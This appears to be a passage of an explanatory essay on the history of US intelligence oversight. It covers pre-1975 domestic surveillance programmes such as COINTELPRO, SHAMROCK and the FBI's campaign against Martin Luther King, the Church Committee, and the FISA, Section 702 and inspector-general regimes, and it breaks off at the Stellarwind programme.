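# What the history of intelligence oversight teaches about AI and the concentration of executive power

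## Surveillance of Americans before 1975 and how it was exposed

Congress and the courts built the American system of intelligence oversight in the 1970s to control agencies that relied on people to spy. The question is whether that system would restrain a president whose agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) for the same work.

Executive power is the authority to carry out the law and to direct the agencies that do so, and the US Constitution vests it in the president. It becomes concentrated when effective power shifts from legislatures, courts, civil servants and the public to a president or a few officials, which can happen without any change in the written law. Historically, a president who wanted to spy on opponents needed a great many people to do it. Those people cost money, took time, knew only their own part of the work and could refuse. Bureaucratic friction is the general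 term for these obstacles, which slow an order on its way through an agency.

The decades before 1975 are a useful test of how well friction limits surveillance, because little else limited it then. No special court ruled on national-security wiretaps, no congressional committee dealt full-time with intelligence, and the agencies worked mostly in secret.

### The programmes

The best figures come from the Church Committee, the Senate committee that investigated the agencies in 1975 and 1976 under Frank Church, a Democrat from Idaho. *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), the volume on domestic spying in the committee's final report, lists more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files at the headquarters of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), the national police and domestic security agency. The FBI opened 65,000 of them in 1972 alone, and a typical file covered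 more than one person or group. The Bureau also kept a list of people to round up in a national emergency, which at one point held at least 26,000 names.

Besides collecting information, the FBI ran covert operations from 1956 to 1971 to break up domestic groups and discredit individuals. It called these operations COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program", and began them on its own initiative. The officials involved attributed this to Supreme Court rulings that had made it practically impossible to prosecute Communist Party members under the Smith Act, a 1940 law against advocating the overthrow of the government. The Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976), for which staff read more than 20,000 pages of Bureau documents, identified five programmes, aimed at the Communist Party (1956–71), the Socialist Workers Party (1961–69), white hate groups (1964–71), "Black Nationalist-Hate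 Groups" (1967–71) and the New Left (1968–71). The labels were loose, and no one at the Bureau could define "New Left" except as more or less an attitude.

Headquarters approved 2,370 actions. Some were silly, such as mailing *Reader's Digest* reprints to college administrators. But agents also sent anonymous letters to spouses alleging affairs, pressed employers to fire people, and spread false word that a group's member was a police informant, which could get the person killed. In Chicago they wrote to the leader of a street gang that the Black Panthers had "a hit out" for him, hoping he would retaliate. The Church Committee estimated that about 39 percent of actions in the New Left programme were attempts to keep people from speaking, teaching, writing or publishing.

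Supervisors scrutinised the riskier proposals. The agent in charge of the New Left programme testified that before approving a letter meant to split up a couple, he would want to know what the Bureau stood to gain. Another official was sure that, in the cases he knew about, no one had died from being falsely labelled an informant. Asked whether that was luck or planning, he replied that "it just happened that way". Paperwork and review by superiors constrained COINTELPRO somewhat, but the reviewers were checking whether an action was worth the trouble, not whether it was legal.

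The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) exists to gather intelligence abroad, and its 1947 charter denies it any internal security role. Between 1953 and 1973 it nonetheless opened and photographed nearly a quarter of a million first-class letters in the United States, and used them to build a computerised index of almost one and a half million names. One letter it intercepted in 1968 was addressed to Richard Nixon, then a candidate for president. The FBI opened at least 130,000 letters in eight cities between 1940 and 1966, then ended its own programme but kept accepting copies from the CIA. Both agencies had begun opening mail on their own initiative. In 1970 their heads signed a document for President Nixon as part of a wider proposal later called the Huston Plan. They correctly stated that mail opening was illegal, falsely stated that it had stopped, and proposed to resume it. Nixon approved,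 then withdrew his approval five days later, but the CIA continued to open letters.

The CIA set up Operation CHAOS in 1967 under pressure from the White House. President Lyndon Johnson wanted to know whether foreign powers were behind the protests over Vietnam and race. By 1973 the operation had indexed some 300,000 people in a computer system and created separate files on about 7,200 Americans and more than 100 domestic groups.

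SHAMROCK was larger still. In August 1945 Army signals officers asked the three big international telegraph companies to keep giving them access to foreign governments' telegrams now that the war was ending. The companies' lawyers advised that this would be illegal in peacetime, but the companies agreed on condition that the Attorney General personally promise to protect them from lawsuits and that the government move at once to legalise the arrangement. In 1947 Defense Secretary James Forrestal told them that President Harry Truman approved and that they would face no criminal liability, at least while that administration lasted. Officials repeated the assurance in 1949. According to the Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*, there is no evidence that the companies ever asked for it again.

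Truman created the National Security Agency (NSA) by secret directive in 1952 to intercept foreign communications. The agency took over the arrangement and continued it until May 1975. Two of the companies, RCA Global and ITT, gave it access to nearly every international telegram they carried for Americans. In the later years, analysts reviewed about 150,000 messages a month. The NSA never told the companies that it was reading and passing on Americans' telegrams as well as foreign ones.

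The analysts worked partly from lists of names. From the early 1960s other agencies gave the NSA the names of Americans whose international communications they wanted to see. The Army's intelligence chief, William Yarborough, asked the other agencies on 20 October 1967 for anything they had on foreign influence over civil disturbances, according to the National Security Archive's *National Security Agency Tracking of U.S. Citizens* (2017). The watch lists grew to include antiwar and civil rights activists, among them the minister Ralph Abernathy, and the actor Donald Sutherland. In 1969 the NSA formalised the work under the codename MINARET and told its staff to keep the agency's name off the reports. The agency's director, General Lew Allen, told the Senate in a statement, NSA (1975), that the activity was a response to requirements from outside the agency. He put the number of American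 names at about 1,200, apart from a separate drug list.

That drug list of 450 Americans came from the federal narcotics bureau, which wanted to overhear traffickers arranging deals from public telephones in New York. The bureau had concluded that it could not legally tap the telephones, so it asked the NSA to monitor international circuits instead. The resulting search was much broader, because it gave the NSA access to overseas calls from cities all over the country.

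The Army's surveillance of civilians grew out of its job of sending troops to riots. Between the mid-1960s and 1971, its intelligence units built files on an estimated 100,000 Americans. Their instructions covered anyone "active", however remotely, in a community with "the potential" for disorder, and agents took this literally. They attended a Halloween party for elementary school children in Washington because they suspected a local dissident might be there, and they infiltrated a coalition of church youth groups in Colorado. The Army also held files on Senator Adlai Stevenson and Congressman Abner Mikva, who had attended peaceful political meetings that its agents were watching.

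Tax records were also useful, because an audit can hurt someone without looking political. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) set up a special unit in 1969 as the Nixon White House pressed for action against activist groups. By 1973 the IRS had created intelligence files on more than 11,000 individuals and groups and had opened some tax investigations for political reasons. The FBI had earlier obtained one protest leader's tax returns and tried to provoke an investigation to keep the leader away from the 1968 Democratic National Convention.

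This surveillance relied heavily on people. Informants featured in 83 percent of a random sample of FBI domestic intelligence cases, and electronic surveillance in 5 percent. The FBI's budget for domestic security informants in fiscal 1976 was over $7 million, more than twice what it spent on informants against organised crime. The investigations produced poor results. Between 1960 and 1974 the Bureau conducted over 500,000 investigations of people and groups it classed as "subversive", a figure that counts some leads in the same case separately, and the government prosecuted none of them under the laws against planning or advocating its overthrow. Congress's auditors looked at 17,528 domestic intelligence investigations of individuals from 1974 and found that 1.3 percent had led to a conviction. The FBI objected that counting individuals was unfair because it left out investigations of groups.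 Neither the expense nor the poor results seem to have stopped the agencies. The CIA kept opening letters even though the labour required limited how many it could open in a year.

Presidents' responsibility varied from case to case. The Church Committee found that every administration from Franklin Roosevelt's to Nixon's, Democratic and Republican, had permitted agencies to handle essentially political intelligence, and had sometimes encouraged it. Roosevelt asked the FBI to file the names of citizens who sent telegrams to the White House opposing his defence policy. John F. Kennedy's administration had the FBI wiretap a congressional staff member, three executive officials, a lobbyist and a law firm. Johnson asked for checks on his critics and on the staff of Barry Goldwater, his Republican opponent in 1964. Nixon authorised wiretaps that brought the White House purely political or personal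 information, some of it about a Supreme Court justice.

In the committee's examples, Truman received reports on labour unions' negotiating plans and journalists' publishing plans, and Dwight Eisenhower, a Republican, received reports on Eleanor Roosevelt's social contacts with foreign officials. Much of this came in letters to their aides from J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director from 1924 to 1972, and he may well have sent it without being asked. Unrequested reports may be a harder problem than improper orders from a president, since a director who supplies each new president with secrets about other people becomes difficult to dismiss.

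### The campaign against Martin Luther King

The FBI initially had a security reason to investigate Martin Luther King Jr. because it suspected that two of his advisers were Communists. Some members of Congress were also claiming that a Communist conspiracy was behind the civil rights bills. According to APM Reports' *King's FBI File*, the FBI opened a major investigation in October 1962 into King and his organisation, the Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC), which was committed to non-violence.

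Hoover had other reasons. King had remarked in print in 1959 on how few Black agents the FBI employed, and in 1962 he criticised the Bureau for not pursuing civil rights violations in the South. A House committee that later investigated King's murder traced the feud through the Bureau's files in a report the National Archives holds as *Findings on MLK Assassination*. In February 1962, when a subordinate asked whether to warn King about an adviser's suspected background, Hoover wrote in the margin that "King is no good anyway."

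In April 1962 the Bureau's Atlanta office reported no significant Communist influence on King, and Hoover responded by having King's name added to an index of people to watch in an emergency. In August 1963 the Domestic Intelligence Division concluded in a study that the Communist Party's efforts among Black Americans had largely failed. Hoover wrote back that the memo reminded him of those the division had sent when Fidel Castro took over Cuba, in which it said Castro was not a Communist.

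The division reversed itself within days, although the evidence had not changed. Its head, William Sullivan, wrote that "the Director is correct" and that, after the "I Have a Dream" speech, the Bureau must mark King as the most dangerous Black leader in the country. Agents from the division testified years later that their original finding had been their honest professional judgement and still was.

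Attorney General Robert Kennedy approved a wiretap on King in October 1963. On 23 December FBI officials met for nine hours to discuss ways of "neutralizing King as an effective Negro leader", and about two weeks later agents hid a microphone in his room at the Willard Hotel in Washington. They hid at least fourteen more over the next two years. Unlike the wiretap, the microphones did not need the Attorney General's approval, because until 1965 the FBI director could authorise them himself. Agents at first had orders to listen for Communist contacts, but gathering material about King's private life soon became a main aim.

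In late 1964, shortly before King received the Nobel Peace Prize, the FBI mailed him a tape from the hotel rooms with an anonymous letter. The letter said "there is only one thing left for you to do" and gave him 34 days to do it. His associates said he took this as a call to kill himself. Sullivan testified that Hoover had authorised the package. The House committee treated his testimony with caution because he had fallen out with Hoover, and it could not establish who was personally responsible.

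By then the Bureau's campaign against King had little to do with Communism. The Church Committee found that the Bureau asked Cardinal Spellman to help prevent a meeting between King and the Pope, and tried to persuade two colleges not to give King degrees and to block a possible $3 million Ford Foundation grant to the SCLC. In March 1968, a month before his murder, its field offices had instructions to keep him from becoming a "messiah" who might give up non-violence. After his death, officials worked to stop his birthday from becoming a national holiday.

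The House committee attributed the length of the campaign against King to Hoover's personal dislike of him and called national security "a convenient rationalization", though it accepted that the original inquiry had other causes too. A Justice Department task force, whose findings The Black Vault (2025) reproduces from released files, found an arguable basis for opening the investigation but said the Bureau should have closed it in 1963. It judged the harassment clearly improper, but by the time it reported it was too late to prosecute anyone. Hoover's grudge explains a good deal about King's case but much less about the similar operations the Bureau ran against hundreds of obscure people. Even in King's case, a grudge could become a five-year campaign only in an organisation where experts would abandon a correct finding because the director disliked it.

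### How the programmes came out

People outside the chain of command exposed most of the surveillance programs. The Army's was the first to become public, in January 1970, when Christopher Pyle, a former captain in Army intelligence, described it in a magazine article. Senator Sam Ervin then opened an inquiry.

On the night of 8 March 1971, burglars calling themselves the Citizens' Commission to Investigate the FBI broke into a small Bureau office in Media, Pennsylvania, and mailed copies of its files to newspapers and members of Congress. One document contained the word COINTELPRO without explaining it. Hoover ended the programmes the next month, when they were at risk of public exposure. Carl Stern, a television reporter, had to sue to obtain documents explaining the word, which he received in December 1973. By then, the Watergate scandal had deepened public mistrust and added to the calls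 for investigation (HeinOnline, 2026). The tax files surfaced in 1973, during the same scandal.

The NSA's watch lists ended after an ordinary criminal prosecution led the Justice Department to them. In 1973 Henry Petersen, a senior lawyer there, asked the agencies about possible electronic surveillance in connection with the prosecution. He discovered the lists, which his department had not known about and no overseer had found. In one case the government dropped the charges after the NSA admitted intercepting communications. Attorney General Elliot Richardson advised the agency that the lists were of "questionable legality"; Allen, the NSA's new director, had already suspended the reports. The public did not learn of the programme for another two years.

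On 22 December 1974, Seymour Hersh reported in *The New York Times* that the CIA had run a massive illegal operation against the antiwar movement and other dissidents, and had opened mail. Within weeks the Senate set up the Church Committee. The House created its own inquiry, later called the Pike Committee after its chairman, Otis Pike. Pike fought the White House over secret documents, and in January 1976 the House voted not to release his report. *The Village Voice*, a New York weekly, printed much of it the following month.

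The Church Committee got further. Pyle joined its staff, as did L. Britt Snider, a lawyer from Ervin's inquiry. Snider recalled in *Unlucky SHAMROCK* that he was 30 when he and one colleague were assigned to investigate the NSA, which was regarded as the most secretive agency of all. The NSA ended SHAMROCK in May 1975, while the investigation was under way. On 29 October, the committee opened public hearings on the NSA, and Church observed that most Americans did not know the agency's name, according to the transcript in the committee's *Intelligence Activities* (1975). Allen testified about the watch lists, and a week later Church made a public statement about the telegrams.

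| Programme | Began | Became public | Hidden for about |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FBI mail opening | 1940 | 1975 | 35 years |
| SHAMROCK | 1945 | 1975 | 30 years |
| CIA mail opening | 1953 | 1974 | 21 years |
| COINTELPRO | 1956 | 1971–73 | 15 to 17 years |
| NSA watch lists (later MINARET) | early 1960s | 1975 | more than a decade |
| CHAOS | 1967 | 1974 | 7 years |
| Army surveillance of civilians | mid-1960s | 1970 | 5 years |
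| IRS political files | 1969 | 1973 | 4 years |

The Army's programme, which sent agents among the public in many cities, lasted only about five years before a former insider described it publicly. SHAMROCK, which needed a few companies to hand over copies of telegrams and some analysts to read them, lasted thirty years. Eight cases are too few to prove a rule, but the number of people who must know about a programme seems to affect how long it stays secret.

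### The committee's diagnosis

The Church Committee mainly blamed the failure to apply the Constitution's checks and balances to intelligence work at all, rather than a few bad officials. Earlier abuses, such as the mass arrests of immigrant radicals in 1920 and the internment of Japanese Americans, had been largely public, so the victims knew what the government was doing to them and could challenge it in court. The target of a covert programme might never suspect that the government had anything to do with a lost job or a broken marriage. Senator Philip Hart, a member of the committee, admitted that his children had told him for years what the FBI was doing, and that he had assured them it could not happen.

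Vague mandates made this worse. Attorney General Robert Jackson had warned in 1940 that "subversive" had no definite legal meaning, unlike murder or larceny, and that people in office tend to see subversion in anyone who wants to replace them. With no fixed limit, programmes grew. A former White House aide told the senators that an agency starts with the kid with a bomb, moves on to the kid with a picket sign, and ends with the kid who has the opposing candidate's bumper sticker.

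Hardly anyone within the agencies objected on legal grounds. Sullivan testified that in ten years as head of FBI intelligence he had never heard anybody, himself included, ask whether a course of action was lawful. CIA officials knew that opening mail was illegal, but they worried instead about the "flap potential" if it came out.

Supervisors outside the agencies mostly preferred not to know what the agencies were doing. FBI documents show that several Attorneys General, White House advisers and members of a House subcommittee were told at least something about two of the five COINTELPRO programmes, but nothing about the dangerous techniques. The Church Committee found no record that any of them asked for more, and the Bureau treated their silence as permission. One former Attorney General testified that he had been too busy to know what the FBI was doing, and another that political reality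 would have prevented him from stopping it. Congress also passed up chances to look harder, including in 1966, when the Senate voted down a proposed intelligence committee by 61 to 28, according to papers in the Ford Library. Few cases reached the courts, and judges were reluctant to take on the ones that did.

The agencies also hid things from their supervisors, so it is hard to say how much the supervisors would have found if they had been more diligent. In a foreword to the Brennan Center for Justice's *Strengthening Intelligence Oversight* (2015), former committee members Walter Mondale and Gary Hart blamed excessive secrecy for much of the error and abuse. In 1976 the committee had doubted that exposure alone would prevent further abuse. It wanted a law that confined the FBI to investigating what people did, not what they thought or whom they knew, and it wanted outside bodies with the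 power to check compliance. By the end of 1978 Congress had set up permanent intelligence committees in both chambers and passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which put national-security wiretapping inside the United States under court supervision.

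## The oversight institutions built after 1975

Congress regulated some intelligence activities by statute but never passed one comprehensive law for the agencies. It left the rest to rules that a president or an Attorney General can rewrite. The oversight institutions differ in what information they can get, what they can stop, who appoints and removes their leaders, and which earlier abuse prompted their creation.

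### Personal files and FBI investigations

Congress passed the Privacy Act in December 1974, shortly before the Church Committee began its work. The act followed years of disclosures about the files that the Army, the IRS and other agencies kept. It forbids federal agencies to keep records of how Americans exercise their First Amendment rights, such as what they say in public or which meetings they attend. Agencies must publish a description of each set of personal records they hold. People can ask to see their own records and can sue an agency that breaks the rules.

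The Act has wide exceptions. An agency can share records without consent for a "routine use", which the agency defines by publishing a notice. The CIA and law enforcement agencies can exempt their files from most of the Act. They cannot opt out of the First Amendment rule, but that rule does not cover records pertinent to an authorised law enforcement activity. No independent body enforces the Act, and people who do not know that an agency has a file on them are unlikely to sue.

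Much therefore depended on which FBI investigations counted as authorised. Edward Levi, Attorney General under President Gerald Ford, addressed this in guidelines that took effect in April 1976. Robert Keller, the acting head of Congress's auditing office, reviewed their first months in *FBI Domestic Intelligence Operations* (Keller, 1977). He reported that the Bureau could now open a domestic security investigation only into activities that involved, or would involve, both force and a breach of federal law. The activities also had to serve a listed purpose, such as overthrowing the government or depriving people of their civil rights.

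Agents could begin with a preliminary investigation of up to 90 days, which headquarters could extend. They could consult files, public records and informants they already had, but could not plant new informants, record what was written on the outside of a suspect's mail or use wiretaps. A full investigation required headquarters' approval and "specific and articulable facts" pointing to violence. Officials had to consider how serious, likely and immediate the harm was, as well as the danger the investigation posed to privacy and free expression. The Justice Department reviewed each full investigation at least once a year and had to approve in writing any that lasted longer than a year.

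The Bureau's domestic intelligence work shrank quickly. Pending matters fell from 9,814 in June 1975 to 642 two years later, and the number of agents doing this work fell from an estimated 788 to 143. Keller could not say how much of this was due to the guidelines. Protest groups had become less militant, and the Bureau had started dropping weaker cases in August 1975, eight months before the guidelines took effect.

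Keller worried most that Levi's successors could undo the guidelines, because Congress had not put them into law. By November 1977 the unit Levi had created to monitor the FBI had no staff. Later Attorneys General did rewrite the rules. Under a later version, the U.S. Department of Justice's *The Attorney General's Guidelines for Domestic FBI Operations*, agents can open "assessments" without any particular factual basis.

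### The intelligence committees

The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977. Until then, subcommittees of the armed services committees had nominal responsibility for the CIA. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*, Congress had generally trusted the agencies to regulate themselves. The new committees had full-time professional staff. Papers in the Ford Library about a rival plan for a single joint committee list "interference with management" by such a staff as one possible objection.

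A 1980 law requires the agencies to keep both committees "fully and currently informed", including about significant planned activities, and to report illegal activities and significant failures. Loch Johnson, a political scientist who worked for the Church Committee, writes in an essay for Centrum Balticum, a Finnish think tank, that the law made advance reporting mandatory for all intelligence activities. The Congressional Research Service describes a narrower duty, and the law's use of the word "significant" supports that reading. In urgent cases, the president could report a covert action (a secret operation to influence events abroad) after it had started, as long as he did so "in a timely fashion".

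The committees have no veto over an operation. Their main power is over money. Agencies can spend it only on intelligence activities that Congress has authorised, and the committees draft the yearly authorisation bill. The Senate committee can also vote to publish secret information, but if the president objects in writing within five days, the full Senate can decide whether to publish it. Party leaders in each chamber choose the members, so a president cannot dismiss them, though the president's own party may hold the majority. The committees also depend heavily on the agencies to tell them what the agencies are doing.

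### A FISA warrant, step by step

Before 1978, the law on national-security wiretaps was unsettled. The Supreme Court had declined to rule on whether a president could order them without a warrant to gather foreign intelligence, and some lower courts had ruled that he could. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 required a court order for this kind of surveillance inside the United States and created the FISA Court to issue it. The Chief Justice picks the court's eleven judges from among sitting federal judges, for single terms of up to seven years. The president has no part in choosing them and cannot remove them.

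Suppose the FBI suspects an American engineer of secretly passing designs to a foreign intelligence service. An FBI officer writes an application under oath. The U.S. Code requires it to identify the engineer and give facts to support the belief that the engineer is an agent of a foreign power and is using, or is about to use, the telephone or account to be monitored. Because the engineer is an American, the facts must also indicate that a crime has occurred or is about to occur. The officer lists earlier applications, describes the investigative methods already tried and discloses any known evidence in the engineer's favour.

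A senior official then certifies that the information sought is foreign intelligence and that ordinary methods could not reasonably obtain it. Gathering foreign intelligence must be "a significant purpose" of the surveillance. Until 2001 it had to be "the purpose", and the change made it easier to use FISA when the government was also considering a prosecution. Since 2024 the official must also certify that no supporting information comes solely from a political organisation, unless the application names the organisation and explains how investigators corroborated the information. Congress added this requirement after the FBI relied on campaign-funded research in applications to wiretap a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign.

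The Attorney General must approve the application before it goes to a judge. The judge hears only the government's side and decides whether there is probable cause (a reasonable basis in the facts) to believe both claims about the engineer. Speech and other activities that the First Amendment protects cannot be the only evidence. The judge reviews the official's certification more leniently and rejects it only if it is "clearly erroneous". The judge must also check the minimisation procedures, which are the rules on how long the FBI may keep information about Americans, who may see it and when the FBI must hide their names.

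If the application meets these tests, the judge must approve it, with changes if necessary. The order names the target and the type of information sought, and for an American it lasts up to 90 days. To renew it, the FBI must summarise the foreign intelligence it has obtained or explain why it has obtained none. In an emergency the Attorney General can authorise surveillance at once and apply to the court within seven days. The engineer will normally learn of the order only if the government uses the results in a legal proceeding.

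These steps address the way the government wiretapped Martin Luther King, which required only the Attorney General's approval. To target King under FISA, the FBI would have needed evidence that he was working for a foreign power. But if it had persuaded a judge that one of King's advisers was a Soviet agent, it could have tapped the adviser's telephone and heard any calls from King. A FISA judge has no investigators and relies on what the applicant discloses.

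### Section 702, step by step

At first, FISA required the government to make a separate case for each target. This became inconvenient as foreigners' communications increasingly passed through American companies. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, George W. Bush's administration began collecting communications between the United States and other countries without the FISA Court's approval. The programme became public in 2005, as the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) recounts. In January 2007 the court let the government decide for itself whether there was probable cause to link a person to al-Qaeda, but in May it required the government to get the court's approval for each target. The administration complained that this used up resources and left a gap in intelligence. Congress passed a temporary law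 that August and Section 702 in July 2008.

Until Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, the court approved procedures under it rather than individual targets. Congress tightened the rules in April 2024 with the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA) but kept this basic design.

The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, sent the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court a certification for up to a year of surveillance, along with procedures for choosing targets, for minimisation and for searching the data. The statute, *Procedures for targeting certain persons outside the United States*, did not require the certification to list the places or facilities where the government would collect data. The court checked that the certification contained the required statements and that the procedures complied with the statute and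 the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches.

The court normally had 30 days to decide. RISAA required the court to appoint an outside lawyer to advise it, unless it found this inappropriate or likely to cause undue delay. If the judge found a defect, the government had to either correct it within 30 days or stop the collection, though it could keep collecting while it appealed.

**Choosing targets.** Suppose that in 2025 an NSA analyst wanted the emails of a chemicals broker abroad who might be supplying fentanyl makers. RISAA had added drug trafficking of this kind to the definition of foreign intelligence. Under the approved procedures, the analyst had to conclude that the broker was a foreigner outside the United States who was likely to have such information. The analyst did not need probable cause that the broker was a criminal or a spy, and no judge saw the name beforehand.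 The law forbade targeting the broker in order to spy on a particular person in the United States. RISAA required Justice Department lawyers to review every target at least once a year to check that none was a known American, and the department's inspector general audited a sample of targeting decisions.

**Collection from companies.** The government next ordered a company, such as the broker's email provider, to hand over the messages. The company received payment and protection from lawsuits. It could challenge the order before the FISA Court, but if it lost and still refused, the court could punish it for contempt. This gave a legal basis to the kind of cooperation that the telegraph companies had provided under SHAMROCK in return for officials' private assurances. RISAA extended the duty to any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, except homes,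 hotels, restaurants and community facilities. It also banned the collection of messages that merely mentioned a target.

**Minimisation.** If an American pharmacist had written to the broker, the government would now have the pharmacist's messages too. The law allowed this, which is known as incidental collection. The minimisation procedures restricted how long agencies could keep such messages and generally required them to hide an American's name in reports. Agencies could still include the name where readers needed it to understand the intelligence, and could pass on evidence of a crime. RISAA barred the FBI from loading the raw messages into its analysis systems unless the target was relevant to an open, full national security investigation. The FBI's director could make an exception in urgent cases but had to tell Congress within three working days.

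**US-person queries.** An FBI agent might later search the collected data for the pharmacist's name or email address. Under FISA, US persons include permanent residents as well as citizens. The agent did not need a warrant, but RISAA required annual training, a written factual reason and advance approval from a supervisor or a lawyer. The FBI's deputy director had to approve searches for elected officials, candidates, political organisations and journalists. An FBI lawyer had to approve batch searches and searches for religious organisations. The law kept political appointees out of this approval process. It also banned searches meant only to find evidence of a crime, with exceptions for threats to life and for material the government had to produce in litigation.

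The detailed approval rules applied only to the FBI. Even there, an executive official whose superior the president could dismiss decided whether to search for a president's opponents. In February 2025 a federal district court ruled that the Constitution generally requires a warrant for US-person queries. The judge still refused to exclude the evidence because agents had reasonably believed they were acting lawfully.

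**Compliance reports.** At least every six months, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence assessed whether the agencies were following the procedures and reported to the court and to the intelligence and judiciary committees. RISAA required the FBI to audit each US-person query within 180 days and to publish the yearly total. The FBI had to keep a record of each query, including who ran it and why, and anyone reviewing the queries depended on that record. RISAA also let senior members of Congress attend the court's hearings. If the FBI searched for a member of Congress, its director had to tell that member and congressional leaders, but could delay doing so to protect an investigation.

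### Executive orders instead of charters

FISA leaves out a good deal of intelligence work, including most of what the agencies collect abroad without help from American companies. The Church Committee wanted Congress to pass laws covering the whole field. According to the Congressional Research Service (2004), the committee made about 183 recommendations, and the main one was a comprehensive law with a charter for each agency that defined its job and listed what it could not do. Frank Church wrote in a preface for the committee that adopting its proposals would go a long way toward preventing further abuses.

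Ford acted first, issuing an executive order on 18 February 1976, two months before the committee published its final report. The order restricted surveillance of Americans and created a three-member board to review whether intelligence activities were legal and proper. An executive order binds the agencies, but a president can replace it without asking Congress. The Congressional Research Service says presidents issued the orders of this period partly to head off further legislation.

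*The Ford Administration, the National Security Agency, and the "Year of Intelligence"* (2020), a historical article, argues that Ford's officials protected the NSA from meaningful regulation by controlling what secret information reached Congress. They offered broad executive orders, narrow statutes and opinions from the government's own lawyers, which made the agencies' work look lawful and weakened the case for a comprehensive law. The administration also helped draft the bill that became FISA.

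This seems right about the NSA's work abroad but too strong about wiretaps at home, where FISA took the final decision away from the executive. Some of the article's evidence also suggests that the new rules changed how the NSA worked. The agency's general counsel's office played practically no part in operations before the mid-1970s but became central to them once FISA passed.

In 1978 Senator Walter Huddleston and Representative Edward Boland introduced a bill of more than 170 pages to give the intelligence agencies charters. Some critics thought it would legitimise covert actions at odds with American ideals, while others thought its restrictions would hamper the agencies. The bill never got out of committee. A second attempt in 1980 drew heavier criticism, and Congress passed only a short law on reporting to the intelligence committees. In 1992 Congress added basic charters to the National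 Security Act, but these mainly assigned responsibilities and left out the 1978 bill's long list of bans. Congress never passed the law on FBI domestic investigations that the Church Committee had wanted. The ban on assassination, which the committee had also proposed, rests on an executive order.

That order is Executive Order 12333, which President Ronald Reagan signed in December 1981 to replace the orders of Ford and his successor, Jimmy Carter. The Congressional Research Service describes it as a partial relaxation, with more emphasis on what agencies may do than on what they may not. Reagan also dropped propriety as a test for approving operations. An agency can collect, keep and share information about Americans only under procedures that its head issues and the Attorney General approves. The Attorney General must also find probable cause before an agency uses the most intrusive methods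 against an American. Since 2008, agencies have also needed a FISA Court order to target an American abroad. But no court reviews the procedures for bulk collection overseas, even though that collection can capture Americans' messages.

### Inspectors general and PCLOB

Inspectors general work inside the agencies. A 1978 law put them in many federal departments, mainly to find fraud and waste, but left out the CIA. The CIA already had an inspector general, who answered to its director, and the Church Committee had recommended making the position stronger. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress created an independent post only in 1989, after the Iran-Contra affair. In that affair, Reagan's officials secretly sold arms to Iran and used some of the money to support rebels in Nicaragua. The House's Pike Committee had called in 1976 for an inspector general covering all the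 intelligence agencies, and Congress created one in 2010.

Inspectors general can examine an agency's records and question its staff, and they report to both the head of the agency and Congress, but they cannot order a programme to stop. The CIA's director can block an investigation to protect vital national security interests, but must explain the decision to the intelligence committees within seven days. The president appoints the inspectors general of the main intelligence agencies, subject to Senate approval, and can dismiss them after giving Congress 30 days' notice and reasons. Inspectors general also have other work, and the Justice Department's inspector general has warned that national security reviews are "resource intensive", according to the Congressional Research Service.

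The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) is the newest of these bodies. Congress created it in 2004, on the advice of the commission that investigated the 11 September attacks, and moved it out of the White House in 2007. It reviews counterterrorism programmes and advises on their effects on privacy and liberty. The board can read secret records and interview officials, but it cannot make an agency follow its advice.

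The president appoints the five members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, with the Senate's approval, to six-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. The law does not specify when a president may remove them. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed three members, along with more than a dozen inspectors general across the government.

| Institution | What it can see | What it can stop | Who appoints and removes | Abuse it answered |
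| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Privacy Act (1974) | Published descriptions of files; a person's own records unless exempt | Unlawful record-keeping or sharing, if someone sues | No body of its own; judges hear the lawsuits | Government files on dissenters |
| Levi guidelines (1976) | FBI reports to the Justice Department | FBI domestic security investigations | President appoints the Attorney General with Senate approval and can dismiss them | FBI investigations of "subversives" |
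| Intelligence committees (1976–77) | What agencies report or hand over | Funding, but not individual operations | Party leaders in each chamber | Congress's failure to supervise the agencies |
| FISA Court (1978) | The government's applications, procedures and compliance reports | Surveillance that fails the legal tests; under Section 702, defective procedures | Chief Justice picks sitting judges; president cannot remove them | Wiretaps and microphones without warrants |
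| Executive Order 12333 (1981) | Agency procedures and requests that reach the Attorney General | Procedures or intrusive surveillance the Attorney General rejects | President can dismiss the Attorney General and rewrite the order | CIA spying at home, which Ford's order first addressed |
| Inspectors general (1978; CIA 1989) | Their own agency's records and staff | Nothing directly; they report misconduct | President appoints the main ones with Senate approval and can dismiss them after notice | Fraud and waste; at the CIA, Iran-Contra |
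| PCLOB (2004) | Records of counterterrorism programmes | Nothing directly; it advises | President appoints with Senate approval; law silent on removal | No single abuse; wider surveillance powers after 2001 |

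## Whether oversight has limited surveillance since 1978

The institutions built after 1975 clearly changed how the intelligence agencies work, but it is much less clear that they reduced spying on Americans. Lawyers now review operations whose legality hardly anyone questioned in 1970, and the agencies report their own mistakes to a court.

Many intelligence officials defend the system, as does Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who served in George W. Bush's Justice Department. They argue that its several layers of review find and correct errors. Critics, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Brennan Center and the law professors Margo Schlanger and Michael Glennon, argue that the system has done more to make surveillance lawful than to limit it. Both sides cite many of the same episodes, starting with the biggest known departure from FISA since Congress passed it.

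### The warrantless programme and the phone records

In October 2001, President Bush began a surveillance programme, codenamed Stellarwind, that bypassed the FISA Court. The NSA collected international calls and emails when it believed one of the parties had links to al-Qaeda. It also collected bulk records of Americans' calls and emails, including those of people nobody suspected of anything. These records showed who had contacted whom and when. Justice Department lawyers advised that the president's powers as commander-in-chief overrode FISA. The White House refused to show their opinion to the NSA's general counsel.

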